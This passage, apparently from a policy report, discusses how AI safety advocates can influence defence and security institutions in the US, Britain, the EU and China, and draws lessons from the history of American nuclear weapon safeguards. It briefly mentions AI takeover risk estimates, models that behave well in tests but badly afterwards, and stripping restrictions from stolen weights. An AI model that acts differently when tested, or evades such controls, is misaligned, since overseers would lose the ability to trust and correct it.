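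That September Leicht extended the argument to public campaigning in general. Useful policies change as the technology does, but a movement commits its members to a slogan. A limit on training that made sense for the models of 2023 might be useless two years later, and supporters may see any revision as a betrayal. People who join because they dislike technology companies may also take over the movement. And once funders have visibly paid to organise the public, politicians can dismiss even people who would have complained without the funding.

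Some of this came true in 2026. Opponents accused Humans First of being artificial, officials tried to discredit anyone who was worried by linking them to effective altruism, and the election focused on electricity bills rather than catastrophe. But the prediction about politicians was too pessimistic. Well-funded campaigns for safeguards were widely known by autumn, and Democrats still thought the issue worth advertising on. Leicht had also observed in *The devil you know* that Trump's technology allies get their way mainly on subjects few voters care about. If so, making AI a more prominent issue weakens people like Sacks, even if it makes policy cruder.

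Many advocates now think AI safety mainly lacks political will. They argue that more research will achieve little until someone makes AI companies act, because the companies have not adopted even the precautions that researchers already recommend. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a group that studies how to control AI, once estimated the chance of an AI takeover at about 45% if governments and companies carried on much as they were, and about 7% under a strong international agreement. Such figures are informed guesses, and he has since estimated a smaller difference. Someone who believes the higher figure will risk a good deal of political embarrassment to reduce the danger, but an official who thinks the danger is tiny has no reason to accept the argument.

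These advocates also say that it is too late to worry about making AI a partisan subject. They want many independent people to repeat the warning, because one conversation rarely changes anyone's mind. The political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla found that ten-minute doorstep conversations moved attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile of opinion to roughly the 53rd. One campaigner counted 40 members of Congress who had publicly discussed AGI or loss of control by mid-2026, up from a handful in early 2023, but only about three of them had gone much beyond discussion.

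Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* adds that advocates should start from what already worries people, including job losses, cyberattacks and mass surveillance. A defence department can do little about jobs, but the other two are clearly part of the security agencies' work. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) showed that groups with different concerns can at least agree on a text. Its supporters include a technology institute of the main American trade union federation, the conservative Institute for Family Studies and ControlAI. Keeping them united behind a particular clause in a defence bill would be harder, and Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* found little cohesion between striking writers, opponents of data centres and researchers worried about superintelligence.

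In Washington, the Center for AI Policy spoke openly about catastrophe in its meetings with congressional staff and called for a licensing system with independent audits. It also endorsed two candidates for Congress. One of them, Representative Tom Kean Jr., later questioned AI companies about their security promises in terms close to the center's own. The center closed in 2025 when its funding ran out.

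Its former staff accept part of the blame. The organisation hired too quickly, put some people in unsuitable jobs and lost two founding members in disputes over direction. But they also think donors judge advocacy more harshly than research. A failed campaign can turn a party against the cause, whereas a failed research project just wastes money. They estimate that less than 3% of AI safety funding goes to advocacy and that US AI governance has about three researchers for every advocate. A well-run organisation with the same message might have survived, so the closure is poor evidence on whether frank lobbying works.

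Both camps could accept a division of labour. Leicht favours narrow groups that speak for a specific constituency, and cites Encode, a youth organisation that has worked on laws against sexual images of children. Research on environmental protest suggests that radical campaigners can make moderates more influential if the public can tell the two apart. That will be difficult for AI safety groups while they share donors, offices and former colleagues. An organisation that wants to advise the Pentagon should probably not run election advertisements, and it should be able to show that it takes no instructions from groups that do.

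An advocate who decides to go public anyway can tell the officials involved beforehand what will appear and when. Some will be angry. Others, who accept the danger but lack the authority to act, may welcome a headline they can show a superior.

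## The same task in Britain, the European Union and China

Some obstacles in Washington are plainly American, such as the association with Biden and the campaign against effective altruism. Others, including secrecy and the dislike of outside direction, may be common to security institutions everywhere. The clearest evidence of this comes from the European Union, whose governments were fighting to keep defence out of its AI law years before Hegseth ran the Pentagon. Britain shows how a safety body can survive by moving closer to the security agencies. There is much less evidence on China.

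### Britain renames its institute

On 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit ended, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told the Munich Security Conference that Britain's AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. Sunak, a Conservative, had founded the institute, and Kyle's Labour government could have closed it or let it decline. Instead, the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* gave it priorities familiar to any interior or defence minister: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse.

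The main addition was work on crime, which a new team would do with the Home Office. Its subjects would include how to stop people using AI to make images of child abuse. The institute would also assess the risks of frontier AI with the Ministry of Defence's research organisation, the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, and would draw on the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ.

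The institute's remit now explicitly excluded bias and freedom of speech. Kyle's statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (2025), said that the staff had never focused on these subjects and that other parts of his department dealt with them. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, also said its focus had been on security from the start. His claim is only partly true. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* contrasts the new remit with the original goal of exploring AI's risks in general, and TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity* notes that "safety" had also covered misinformation and AI's effects on society.

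The press release did not mention loss of control, but García Martínez quotes Kyle warning in Munich that losing control of advanced AI, particularly AGI, "would be catastrophic". Ten days later, in the same month as Vance's Paris speech, he repeated in a statement to Parliament that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. In July 2025 the institute launched the Alignment Project, a research fund of about £15 million.

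The change therefore seems to have protected the work that matters most to people worried about frontier AI and narrowed the rest. The security argument was genuine, which helped. Whittlestone notes that an institute that tracks what AI can do helps a country defend itself against outside threats, and helps ministers who mainly want growth to spot useful technology early. The institute also stayed in the science department, so it could advise the Ministry of Defence without answering to it.

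Critics feared that the influence would run the other way. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) took the partnership with the defence laboratory as a sign that the government was turning to frontier AI for defence despite the technology's security flaws. The announcement mentions only assessing risks, but testers who work closely with a military customer may find it harder to tell that customer to wait. There was already a second conflict, because Kyle's department was courting Anthropic, whose models its institute tested. The same press release announced an agreement with the company to explore AI in public services.

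There is little public evidence of what the Ministry of Defence does with the institute's findings. Advocates could ask through Parliament. Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, to explain the institute's new name. Her committee could ask his successors whether a test result has ever delayed a military system.

### The European Union leaves defence out of its AI law

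The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, does not apply to systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether a ministry or a private company uses them. An essay on Verfassungsblog, a site about constitutional law, dates this wording to the final stage of the negotiations, but governments had pressed for it much earlier.

The European Commission's first draft, in April 2021, excluded only systems with an exclusively military purpose. National governments then extended the exclusion to defence and national security. When their ambassadors met on 18 November 2022, France's representative said that the exclusion "must be maintained at all costs", according to minutes quoted in Investigate Europe's *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation*. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, EU Council adopts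 its position for future interinstitutional negotiations* reports that a number of member states wanted the exclusion.

That meeting took place twelve days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when few politicians had heard of AI safety advocates and nobody attending had to worry about Trump. France evidently resisted outside control over its security services without a culture war to prompt it.

The governments had a reasonable legal case. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24* gives the Act's reasons: the EU treaties leave national security to each country, and defence policy has its own rules under international law. The Act also treats AI as a commercial product and covers uses such as sorting job applications, so it is poorly suited to regulating missiles. These arguments are less convincing for domestic surveillance, where the laws of war offer no protection.

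Most of the documented opposition came from civil liberties groups, notably the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL). ECNL (2022) examined the EU treaty and argued that it appears to distinguish "military" from "defence" matters, so a loosely worded exclusion could cover more than intended. ECNL's opinion piece in EUobserver, *The AI Act should not contain exemptions for 'national security'*, objected that the term has no agreed definition and is open to abuse. The group also warned in EDRi's *Potential loopholes in the AI Act could allow use of intrusive tech* (2023) that the Council of Europe, a separate human rights body, was considering the same exclusion for its AI treaty. That treaty now leaves out national defence as well.

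These campaigners lost most of the argument, but the Act kept the word "exclusively". It therefore does not cover an image-recognition system sold only to armies, but it does apply if the police start using the same system for ordinary law enforcement. Verfassungsblog expects problems with this boundary because national security and public security are hard to tell apart, and suggests that other laws or a future court ruling may limit the exclusion.

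The word also matters for frontier models. An army that wants a leading language model will usually buy one that its developer also sells to civilians, and the Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. A defence ministry may therefore benefit from safety work that nobody could have required it to commission.

Advocates can also seek conditions on public funding. The regulation that created the European Defence Fund in 2021 bars funding for lethal autonomous weapons that do not allow meaningful human control over decisions to strike people. The EU could set this condition although it had no power to tell France which weapons to build. National parliaments have similar leverage where they approve defence spending. Germany's parliament has traditionally voted on individual arms purchases above €25 million, which gives a member of its budget committee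 a chance to ask how testers measured a system's failure rate.

NATO adopted principles for military AI in 2021 that, like the Pentagon's, include reliability and governability. Modulos' *AI governance for defense across military, dual-use and civilian AI* explains that such principles reach suppliers through procurement and programme terms. Modulos sells compliance software and benefits if companies think they have many rules to follow, but American contracts use the same mechanism. There is little evidence that it works, and there seems to be no public account of an AI safety group getting a specific test into a European defence contract.

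### Advocacy inside China

Many bodies share responsibility for AI policy in China. Seven agencies issued the 2023 rules on generative AI, including the public security, science and industry ministries. The Cyberspace Administration, which is both a party office and a state regulator, led the group. Those rules cover services offered to the public. The armed forces answer to the Central Military Commission, a party body that Xi chairs, so an expert who has persuaded the Cyberspace Administration may not have reached anyone who buys weapons.

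Language is less of an obstacle in Beijing than in Washington. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so an institute can move from one to the other without changing its name. At his meeting with Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Xi said the two countries should ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). China had used nearly the same words in its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023. An expert in Beijing who wants more research on loss of control can therefore present it as carrying out Xi's instructions, which is safer than presenting it as a warning that the leadership has missed something.

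Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, has taken a cooperative approach of this kind. A public campaign like ControlAI's would be far riskier in Beijing. In 2025 Concordia AI published a framework for managing frontier AI risks with the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute. The framework sets "red lines" that developers should not cross and "yellow lines" that serve as early warnings. Working with a state-backed laboratory gives such proposals a respectable route to officials, but it also makes their influence nearly impossible to measure, because when an official document mentions loss of control, outsiders cannot tell whether Concordia AI, a government scientist or a foreign report was responsible.

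There is even less evidence of what the Chinese military thinks. Some officers and defence researchers have published articles questioning whether commanders can trust AI that they cannot explain or test. But they write within political limits, and their articles do not set procurement rules. The military's English-language website reprinted *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the official list of results from Xi's visit to Washington in September, from the state news agency Xinhua. This shows little more than that the military knows the official line.

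Foreign advocates therefore learn most about Chinese policy when Beijing negotiates with someone who publishes a separate account.

### Washington and Beijing discuss military AI

On 16 November 2024 Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) adds that they stressed the need to develop military AI in "a prudent and responsible manner". According to a briefing transcript kept by The American Presidency Project, this was the first time the two countries had made the nuclear statement.

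The commitment was modest. It covered the decision itself but not AI that interprets radar signals or recommends a response, and it included no way to check compliance. Biden gave up nothing new, because the framework accompanying NSM-25 had imposed a similar rule on American agencies a few weeks earlier. But the statement showed that Beijing would agree to language on military AI if it was narrow and applied equally to both sides.

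Trump and Xi agreed to a new round of AI talks at their Beijing summit in May 2026. Former American officials defended the idea in terms a hawk could accept, arguing that the talks would give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*).

The talks went partly through economic officials. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes a September discussion as part of the trade consultations, and Bessent became the main American voice on the subject. During Xi's visit later that month, the two governments set up a regular AI dialogue, with its next meeting due in November, and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents. The official texts printed in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) are almost the same, except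 that the American text has "super intelligence" where the Chinese text has "AI". China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, described the aim as preventing the "misuse and abuse of AI", according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). That phrase more naturally describes the use of AI by criminals and hostile states than an AI system acting on its own.

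The incident channel could help in the situation RAND simulated, where officials could not tell a Chinese attack from a rogue AI. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing in the public statements about who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Under a separate arrangement, the two militaries promised to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) called the Chinese statement "light on details". If the two arrangements stay separate, a civilian may receive the warning while a military officer decides whether to retaliate.

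In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). It is unclear whether the dialogue's planned November meeting took place.

The most ambitious claim came after the Shenzhen summit and rests mainly on one interview with Bessent. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, he gave two versions of what the leaders had agreed. In one, people should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the other, neither side should launch a "major military operation" without human involvement.

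These rules are very different, because the second would let a general order an attack and leave hundreds of drones to choose their own targets. The first might forbid that, and might also go further than Directive 3000.09. Xinhua's account of the meeting includes Xi's sentence about human control but no agreement on military AI. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, nine days later, neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

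Neither country slowed its competition for the talks. The Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips in the same week, and in Shenzhen Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Even so, if a Pentagon contact asks whether China would accept the same rule, an advocate can answer that Bessent, the Treasury secretary, says Xi already has, and ask which of the two versions the Pentagon will write into its directive. It would be wrong to say that Beijing has confirmed the agreement.

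### Access, secrecy and acceptable language

| | Britain | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom advocates can reach | Ministers, parliamentary committees, the institute's staff | EU institutions on civilian AI and shared funding; national ministries and parliaments on defence | Officials, mostly through state-backed institutes and trusted experts |
| What is hardest to see | What defence and intelligence bodies do with test results | Bargaining between governments, and national security uses | Nearly all military policy and internal debate |
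| Language officials accept | Security, crime, protecting the public | National responsibility, fundamental rights, reliable equipment | Human control, preventing misuse, development together with safety |

Party labels seem to be more of a problem in the United States than in Britain. Labour kept a Conservative prime minister's institute and much of its agenda, whereas Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day. One British example can't prove that the institute would survive every change of government, but it suggests that some of the hostility American advocates meet is a reaction to party labels rather than to their arguments.

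Advocates in London or Brussels would also face a struggle over who sets the rules. European governments wanted to regulate almost everyone's AI except that used by their own military and intelligence agencies, and they objected to who was making the rules as much as to any particular rule. Advocates there will probably do better with a test that a defence ministry can adopt as its own than with another attempt to extend the AI Act.

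## How safety devices came to American nuclear weapons

Armed forces sometimes adopt safeguards that other people thought of first. The American nuclear arsenal is a useful case because historians know the outcome and can read many of the documents. From the late 1950s, analysts, engineers and members of Congress sought protection against accidental or unauthorised explosions, while commanders worried that a safer weapon might fail in a war. Coded locks for weapons in Europe went from a think tank's proposal to a presidential order in less than four years. Engineers who wanted to fix or withdraw older bombs had to press their case for more than fifteen years.

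### Locks for the weapons in Europe

Early thinking about safety tolerated a good deal of risk. A 1957 report from Sandia, the New Mexico laboratory that designs the non-nuclear parts of American bombs, treated accidental explosions as acceptable if they killed about as many Americans in an average year as hurricanes, tornadoes and earthquakes did (Hellman, *Comments on and Analysis of 1957 Sandia Report*).

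Fred Iklé worked at RAND, which the Air Force paid for research. In *On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation*, Iklé (1958) proposed locks on the weapons and wider use of sensors that keep a warhead from firing until it has gone through the conditions of a real attack, such as a missile launch. Sandia was working on such sensors too, and its managers described them to the military as "goofproofers", though they could easily have chosen a less insulting name. Air Force officers replied that they had no "goof off" personnel, according to the National Security Archive (2022), which publishes declassified documents. The services still fitted the sensors between 1959 and 1961.

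Late in 1960, members of Congress toured NATO bases to see who controlled the American weapons there. Chet Holifield, who chaired the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1962), recalled in a closed session that the United States had "just a token custody" and had effectively handed control to its allies. He feared sabotage or a "Colonel's Revolt" in an unstable country.

The committee had brought along Harold Agnew, a weapons scientist from Los Alamos. Earlier that year, Sandia's engineers had told him about a switch that closed only when it received a coded series of electrical pulses. According to *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001), they had designed it as a safety component, and Agnew realised that it could also lock a weapon. The politicians could therefore propose a device to the president as well as complain. Stevens, a retired Sandia safety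 engineer, says the laboratory often showed that something was feasible long before any user asked for it.

President Kennedy issued a directive on unauthorised use in April 1961, listed in the Federation of American Scientists' *NSAM List*, but he did not order the locks for another fourteen months. Three high-level studies took up part of that time, and some concluded that ordinary security was enough. The armed services also insisted on changing the device's name from "prescribed action link" to "permissive action link". Meanwhile, as the National Security Archive also notes, Kennedy and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, stopped sending nuclear weapons to allied forces until plans for locks were under way. The halt gave anyone who wanted deliveries to resume a reason to stop arguing about the locks.

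On 6 June 1962, Kennedy ordered locks on all the nuclear weapons in NATO commands, including those in American hands. This was the largest of five options that his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had set out in a memo included in the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962). The smallest covered only Jupiter missiles and the bombs on allied aircraft ready for immediate take-off. The option Kennedy chose would cost about $23 million and take until August 1964.

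Wiesner said the locks would stop a deranged individual and discourage a military unit from acting alone in a crisis, but he admitted that they could not fully protect a weapon that an organised group had seized. He could also reassure commanders that the mechanism was too simple to make a weapon less reliable, and that in an emergency officials could give the combinations to the Americans guarding the weapons, who would then be as ready as before. The locks were much easier to accept because they could be undone.

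General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, still had doubts about locks on weapons that only Americans handled. He told Holifield's committee that in a nuclear war "communications are going to be tenuous", so troops might be unable to use their weapons if the enemy had destroyed a headquarters. His fear was reasonable, since the committee had found that officers at one base relied on commercial and local telephone lines to reach NATO's commander in Paris. Holifield, one of the locks' most important supporters in Congress, agreed with Lemnitzer and opposed the president's broader version, because he had wanted protection from unreliable allies rather than from American officers.

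Kennedy went ahead with the programme, and the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (March 1963) gave it priority over other work. When the locks' batteries and chargers began causing problems, a Sandia engineer worked with the troops in Europe to solve them.

### Strategic Air Command

Kennedy's order did not cover the bombers and missiles that Strategic Air Command kept in the United States. The command had to be able to retaliate after an attack that might destroy Washington, so Lemnitzer's worry about lost codes applied even more to its weapons. In August 1963 officials put off a decision on locks for the command's Minuteman missiles until they had seen a feasibility report, according to the Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963).

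Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, wrote in 2004 that Strategic Air Command eventually received locks but set every code to eight zeros so that nothing could delay a launch. He said the codes stayed that way until 1977. The Air Force told Congress in 2014 that it had never used eight zeros to enable a Minuteman missile, but Blair stood by his account. An advocate who tells this famous story to a general as fact may lose the argument.

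The command's accidents are much better documented. On 24 January 1961, one of its B-52 bombers broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two four-megaton bombs fell from it. One of them went through most of its arming sequence as it fell, and a single switch in the "safe" position kept it from exploding.

Sandia had already designed a modification that would have made this type of bomb safer in such a crash. Kits were on the way, but the Air Force had not yet installed them. After Goldsboro, officials withdrew the bombs from deployment and stored them until the work was done. Stevens knew of no procedure, then or later, for promptly checking whether the services had installed a safety modification. Advocates who win a technical fix should ask for a list of the systems that have it, with dates.

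### Bob Peurifoy and the older bombs

Two more B-52 crashes, in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968, scattered plutonium. In March 1968 a Pentagon official, Carl Walske, required the chance of a nuclear explosion to be below one in a million in any accident, and below one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions.

Sandia's engineers could not crash a million bombs to test their safety, so they looked for a design that would be safe for physical reasons. They put a barrier around the parts that fire the detonators, to keep out stray electricity. The arming signal has to pass through a "strong link", a switch that lets it through only if it matches a pattern that lightning or a damaged wire would be very unlikely to produce. A "weak link" inside the barrier fails early in a fire, disabling the weapon before the heat can destroy the strong link. Weaver, a Sandia engineer, explains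 that passive features like these let designers claim such low probabilities without any underground nuclear tests.

Bob Peurifoy became Sandia's director of weapon development in September 1973 and decided within months that older bombs carried by aircraft needed the new safety features. He first met resistance within Sandia, where some managers argued that a refit would suggest the laboratory's earlier work had been imperfect, that new weapons would eventually replace the old ones, and that the money should go to research.

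On 15 November 1974 Peurifoy's superior, Glenn Fowler, sent the warning in a letter to the Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran the weapons laboratories. Sandia wanted the government to retire or refit seven types of weapon over ten years, tell the defence secretary about the danger, and meanwhile keep the weapons on alert only where national security absolutely required it. According to Stevens, the government mostly responded by calling for more studies.

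Sandia's Stan Spray began showing visitors circuit boards and other parts that fires and crashes had damaged. By 1990 about 5,000 people had attended these briefings. Two officials reacted angrily to an early version, with comments that Stevens said "defied reason". One was Don Cotter, who had promoted the coded locks in Washington as a Sandia engineer and now chaired the Pentagon committee that oversaw the stockpile. Cotter understood the engineering, but he was now responsible for the weapons that Sandia was calling unsafe, so his reaction fits Halperin's account.

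Stevens sided with Peurifoy in these quarrels and concedes that others may interpret them differently. But the dates show how much harder it was to change weapons the military already had.

| Safeguard | When it was available or proposed | When officials acted | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coded locks in Europe | 1960, Sandia's switch | June 1962, Kennedy's order | About two years |
| Strong and weak links in new bombs | 1972, design principles settled | 1976, first bombs in service | About four years |
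| Taking a doubtful older weapon off alert | November 1974, Fowler's letter on air-delivered weapons | June 1990, the defence secretary's order | More than fifteen years |

Peurifoy and Stevens had more power over new weapons because they could refuse to approve a design without the links. But installing a link did not guarantee that it would be used. Ageing F-4 aircraft in Europe could not send the strong link's signal in flight, and the Air Force chose to have crews bypass the link on the ground. The bombs stood on alert without one of their two main protections against accidental explosion. Stevens had argued that crews should instead send the signal on the ground at the last practicable moment.

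Formal powers also helped to fix a flaw in the Navy's Polaris missile that could have let a crew member launch one by tampering with it. Richard Shay, an Atomic Energy Commission official, rejected the Navy's proposed remedy, and Walske supported him. The Navy had to make changes costing millions of dollars, and Shay got a pay rise.

The last fight was over the SRAM-A, a nuclear missile that B-52s carried on alert. In 1988 a review under Gordon Moe, a consultant and former White House adviser, called the risk of an accident unacceptably high, but officials still did not act. In April 1989 Senator John Glenn, who was in New Mexico to help a colleague's campaign, visited Sandia. Peurifoy briefed him, and Glenn said he would raise the matter with the energy secretary, James Watkins. In spring 1990 the directors of all three weapons laboratories told Congress they were concerned. Days later The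 Washington Post reported that the Pentagon had decided to keep the missile on alert. In June Defence Secretary Dick Cheney temporarily took it off the bombers, and he later made the removal permanent.

The technical case had changed little since the 1970s. But by 1990 a senator who could call a cabinet secretary had heard it, and the press was asking questions. The Cold War was also ending, so taking a missile off alert no longer seemed like much of a sacrifice. Cheney's predecessors probably would not have done the same in 1983, even with Glenn's help.

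Congress had meanwhile asked three physicists, Sidney Drell, John Foster and Charles Townes, to examine the whole stockpile. Foster had advised Holifield's committee on locks thirty years earlier. In their report, the House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), they complained that serious issues had gone "unattended for so many years" and found no technical reason to delay fitting the best available safeguards any further. They proposed "Red Teams" that would challenge each design and could take an unresolved objection to the secretaries of defence and energy. Peurifoy had no such route and had to rely on a senator's visit to New Mexico.

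The panel had less success where safety would have reduced a weapon's performance. It questioned the safety of the W88 warhead on the Navy's Trident II missile. The warhead sat close to a rocket motor whose fuel could detonate, and it did not use the type of explosive that resists fire and impact. The safer explosive would have added size and weight. The Navy kept the W88, which still uses the older type.

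Some critics thought the danger never justified so much attention. The Los Alamos Study Group's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* argued that a dollar spent on safer weapons saved far fewer lives than other federal safety spending. The critics may be right, since no accident with an American weapon has ever caused a nuclear explosion. But the safeguards may be part of the reason, and Goldsboro suggests that luck was too.

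### The scientists who wanted a test ban

Other scientists wanted the government to stop testing nuclear weapons altogether. In January 1958 Linus Pauling, a Nobel-winning chemist, gave the United Nations a petition signed by more than 9,000 scientists. Edward Teller, the physicist who had championed the hydrogen bomb, debated him on television the next month and argued that the danger from fallout was very small. Viewers had little means of telling which of the two famous scientists was right.

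Experts then disagreed about whether cheating could be detected. In August 1958 scientists from both sides of the Cold War concluded in Geneva that a network of about 180 stations could detect tests down to about five kilotons. A few months later Albert Latter of RAND calculated that an explosion in a huge underground cavity might look about 300 times smaller. Hans Bethe, who favoured a ban, checked the theory and had to agree with it. Senators who already disliked the treaty could oppose it on this doubt alone, without proof that anyone could dig such a cavity in secret.

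The dispute affected the scientists differently. Bethe had worked on the hydrogen bomb and kept his place as a presidential adviser. A Senate subcommittee summoned Pauling in 1960 and demanded the names of people who had helped collect signatures. He refused and later won the Nobel Peace Prize, but he had no comparable influence inside the government. The treaty of 1963 ended American and Soviet tests in the atmosphere, which addressed the public's fear of fallout. It allowed underground tests, and the United States carried out more tests after signing it than before.

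The test-ban scientists asked for much more than a lock. Commanders could add a lock and keep their bombs, but a full test ban would have stopped the laboratories from developing new ones. Experts also disagreed far more publicly about a test ban than about locks. RAND and the laboratories had argued about locks mostly in secret, and the laboratory directors broadly agreed by the time they spoke about the SRAM-A in public.

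In 1990, supporters of nuclear testing cited unsafe warheads as a reason to continue. Peurifoy's warnings had become useful to people with a quite different aim, which can happen to any successful safety argument. A congressional committee chairman asked the physicist Ray Kidder how many more tests safety would require. In *Assessment of the Safety of US Nuclear Weapons*, Kidder replied that the arsenal's nuclear safety record was "perfect".

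### Where the comparison with AI fails

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that compare AI with nuclear weapons to learn about governing AI. Most of these works acknowledge large differences between the two. Hatz thinks the comparison can still be useful, partly because it shows which policies would not work.

The government owned the bombs and paid for the laboratories. Kennedy could order a lock and ask Congress for $23 million, and Holifield's committee had legal authority to inspect what the government bought. Private companies build frontier AI models, mostly for civilian customers, so a president doesn't have the same direct control over the models' safeguards.

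AI safety has no equivalent of the strong link. Weapons engineers knew what an unwanted explosion was and which parts had to fail for one to happen. AI researchers do not agree on how to tell whether a model will accept correction, and a model may behave well in a test and badly afterwards. Some have suggested "permissive action links" for AI. In a nuclear weapon, this lock is inside the bomb and stays there if the bomb is stolen, but a thief who copies a model's weights may be able to remove the software that restricts the model.

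Commanders argued with Peurifoy about how likely an accident was and what preventing one was worth, but they never doubted that a hydrogen bomb could destroy a city. Many officials who hear about loss of control of AI do not yet believe that it could cause a catastrophe.

Companies replace AI models much faster than the military replaced nuclear weapons. Spray's damaged circuit boards from 1975 were still good evidence in 1989 because the old bombs were still on the aircraft. An official who takes even one year to study a test of an AI model may find that the company has replaced the model. Rapid replacement has one advantage, since Peurifoy found it far easier to build safety into a new weapon than to modify an old one, but it helps only if someone knows which safety features to build in.

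The comparison works best for AI inside a weapon. The Pentagon buys the whole system, can test whether an operator can stop it, and can refuse delivery if the control fails. A commander will probably ask Lemnitzer's question about what happens when communications fail, and the engineers should have an answer before the first meeting.
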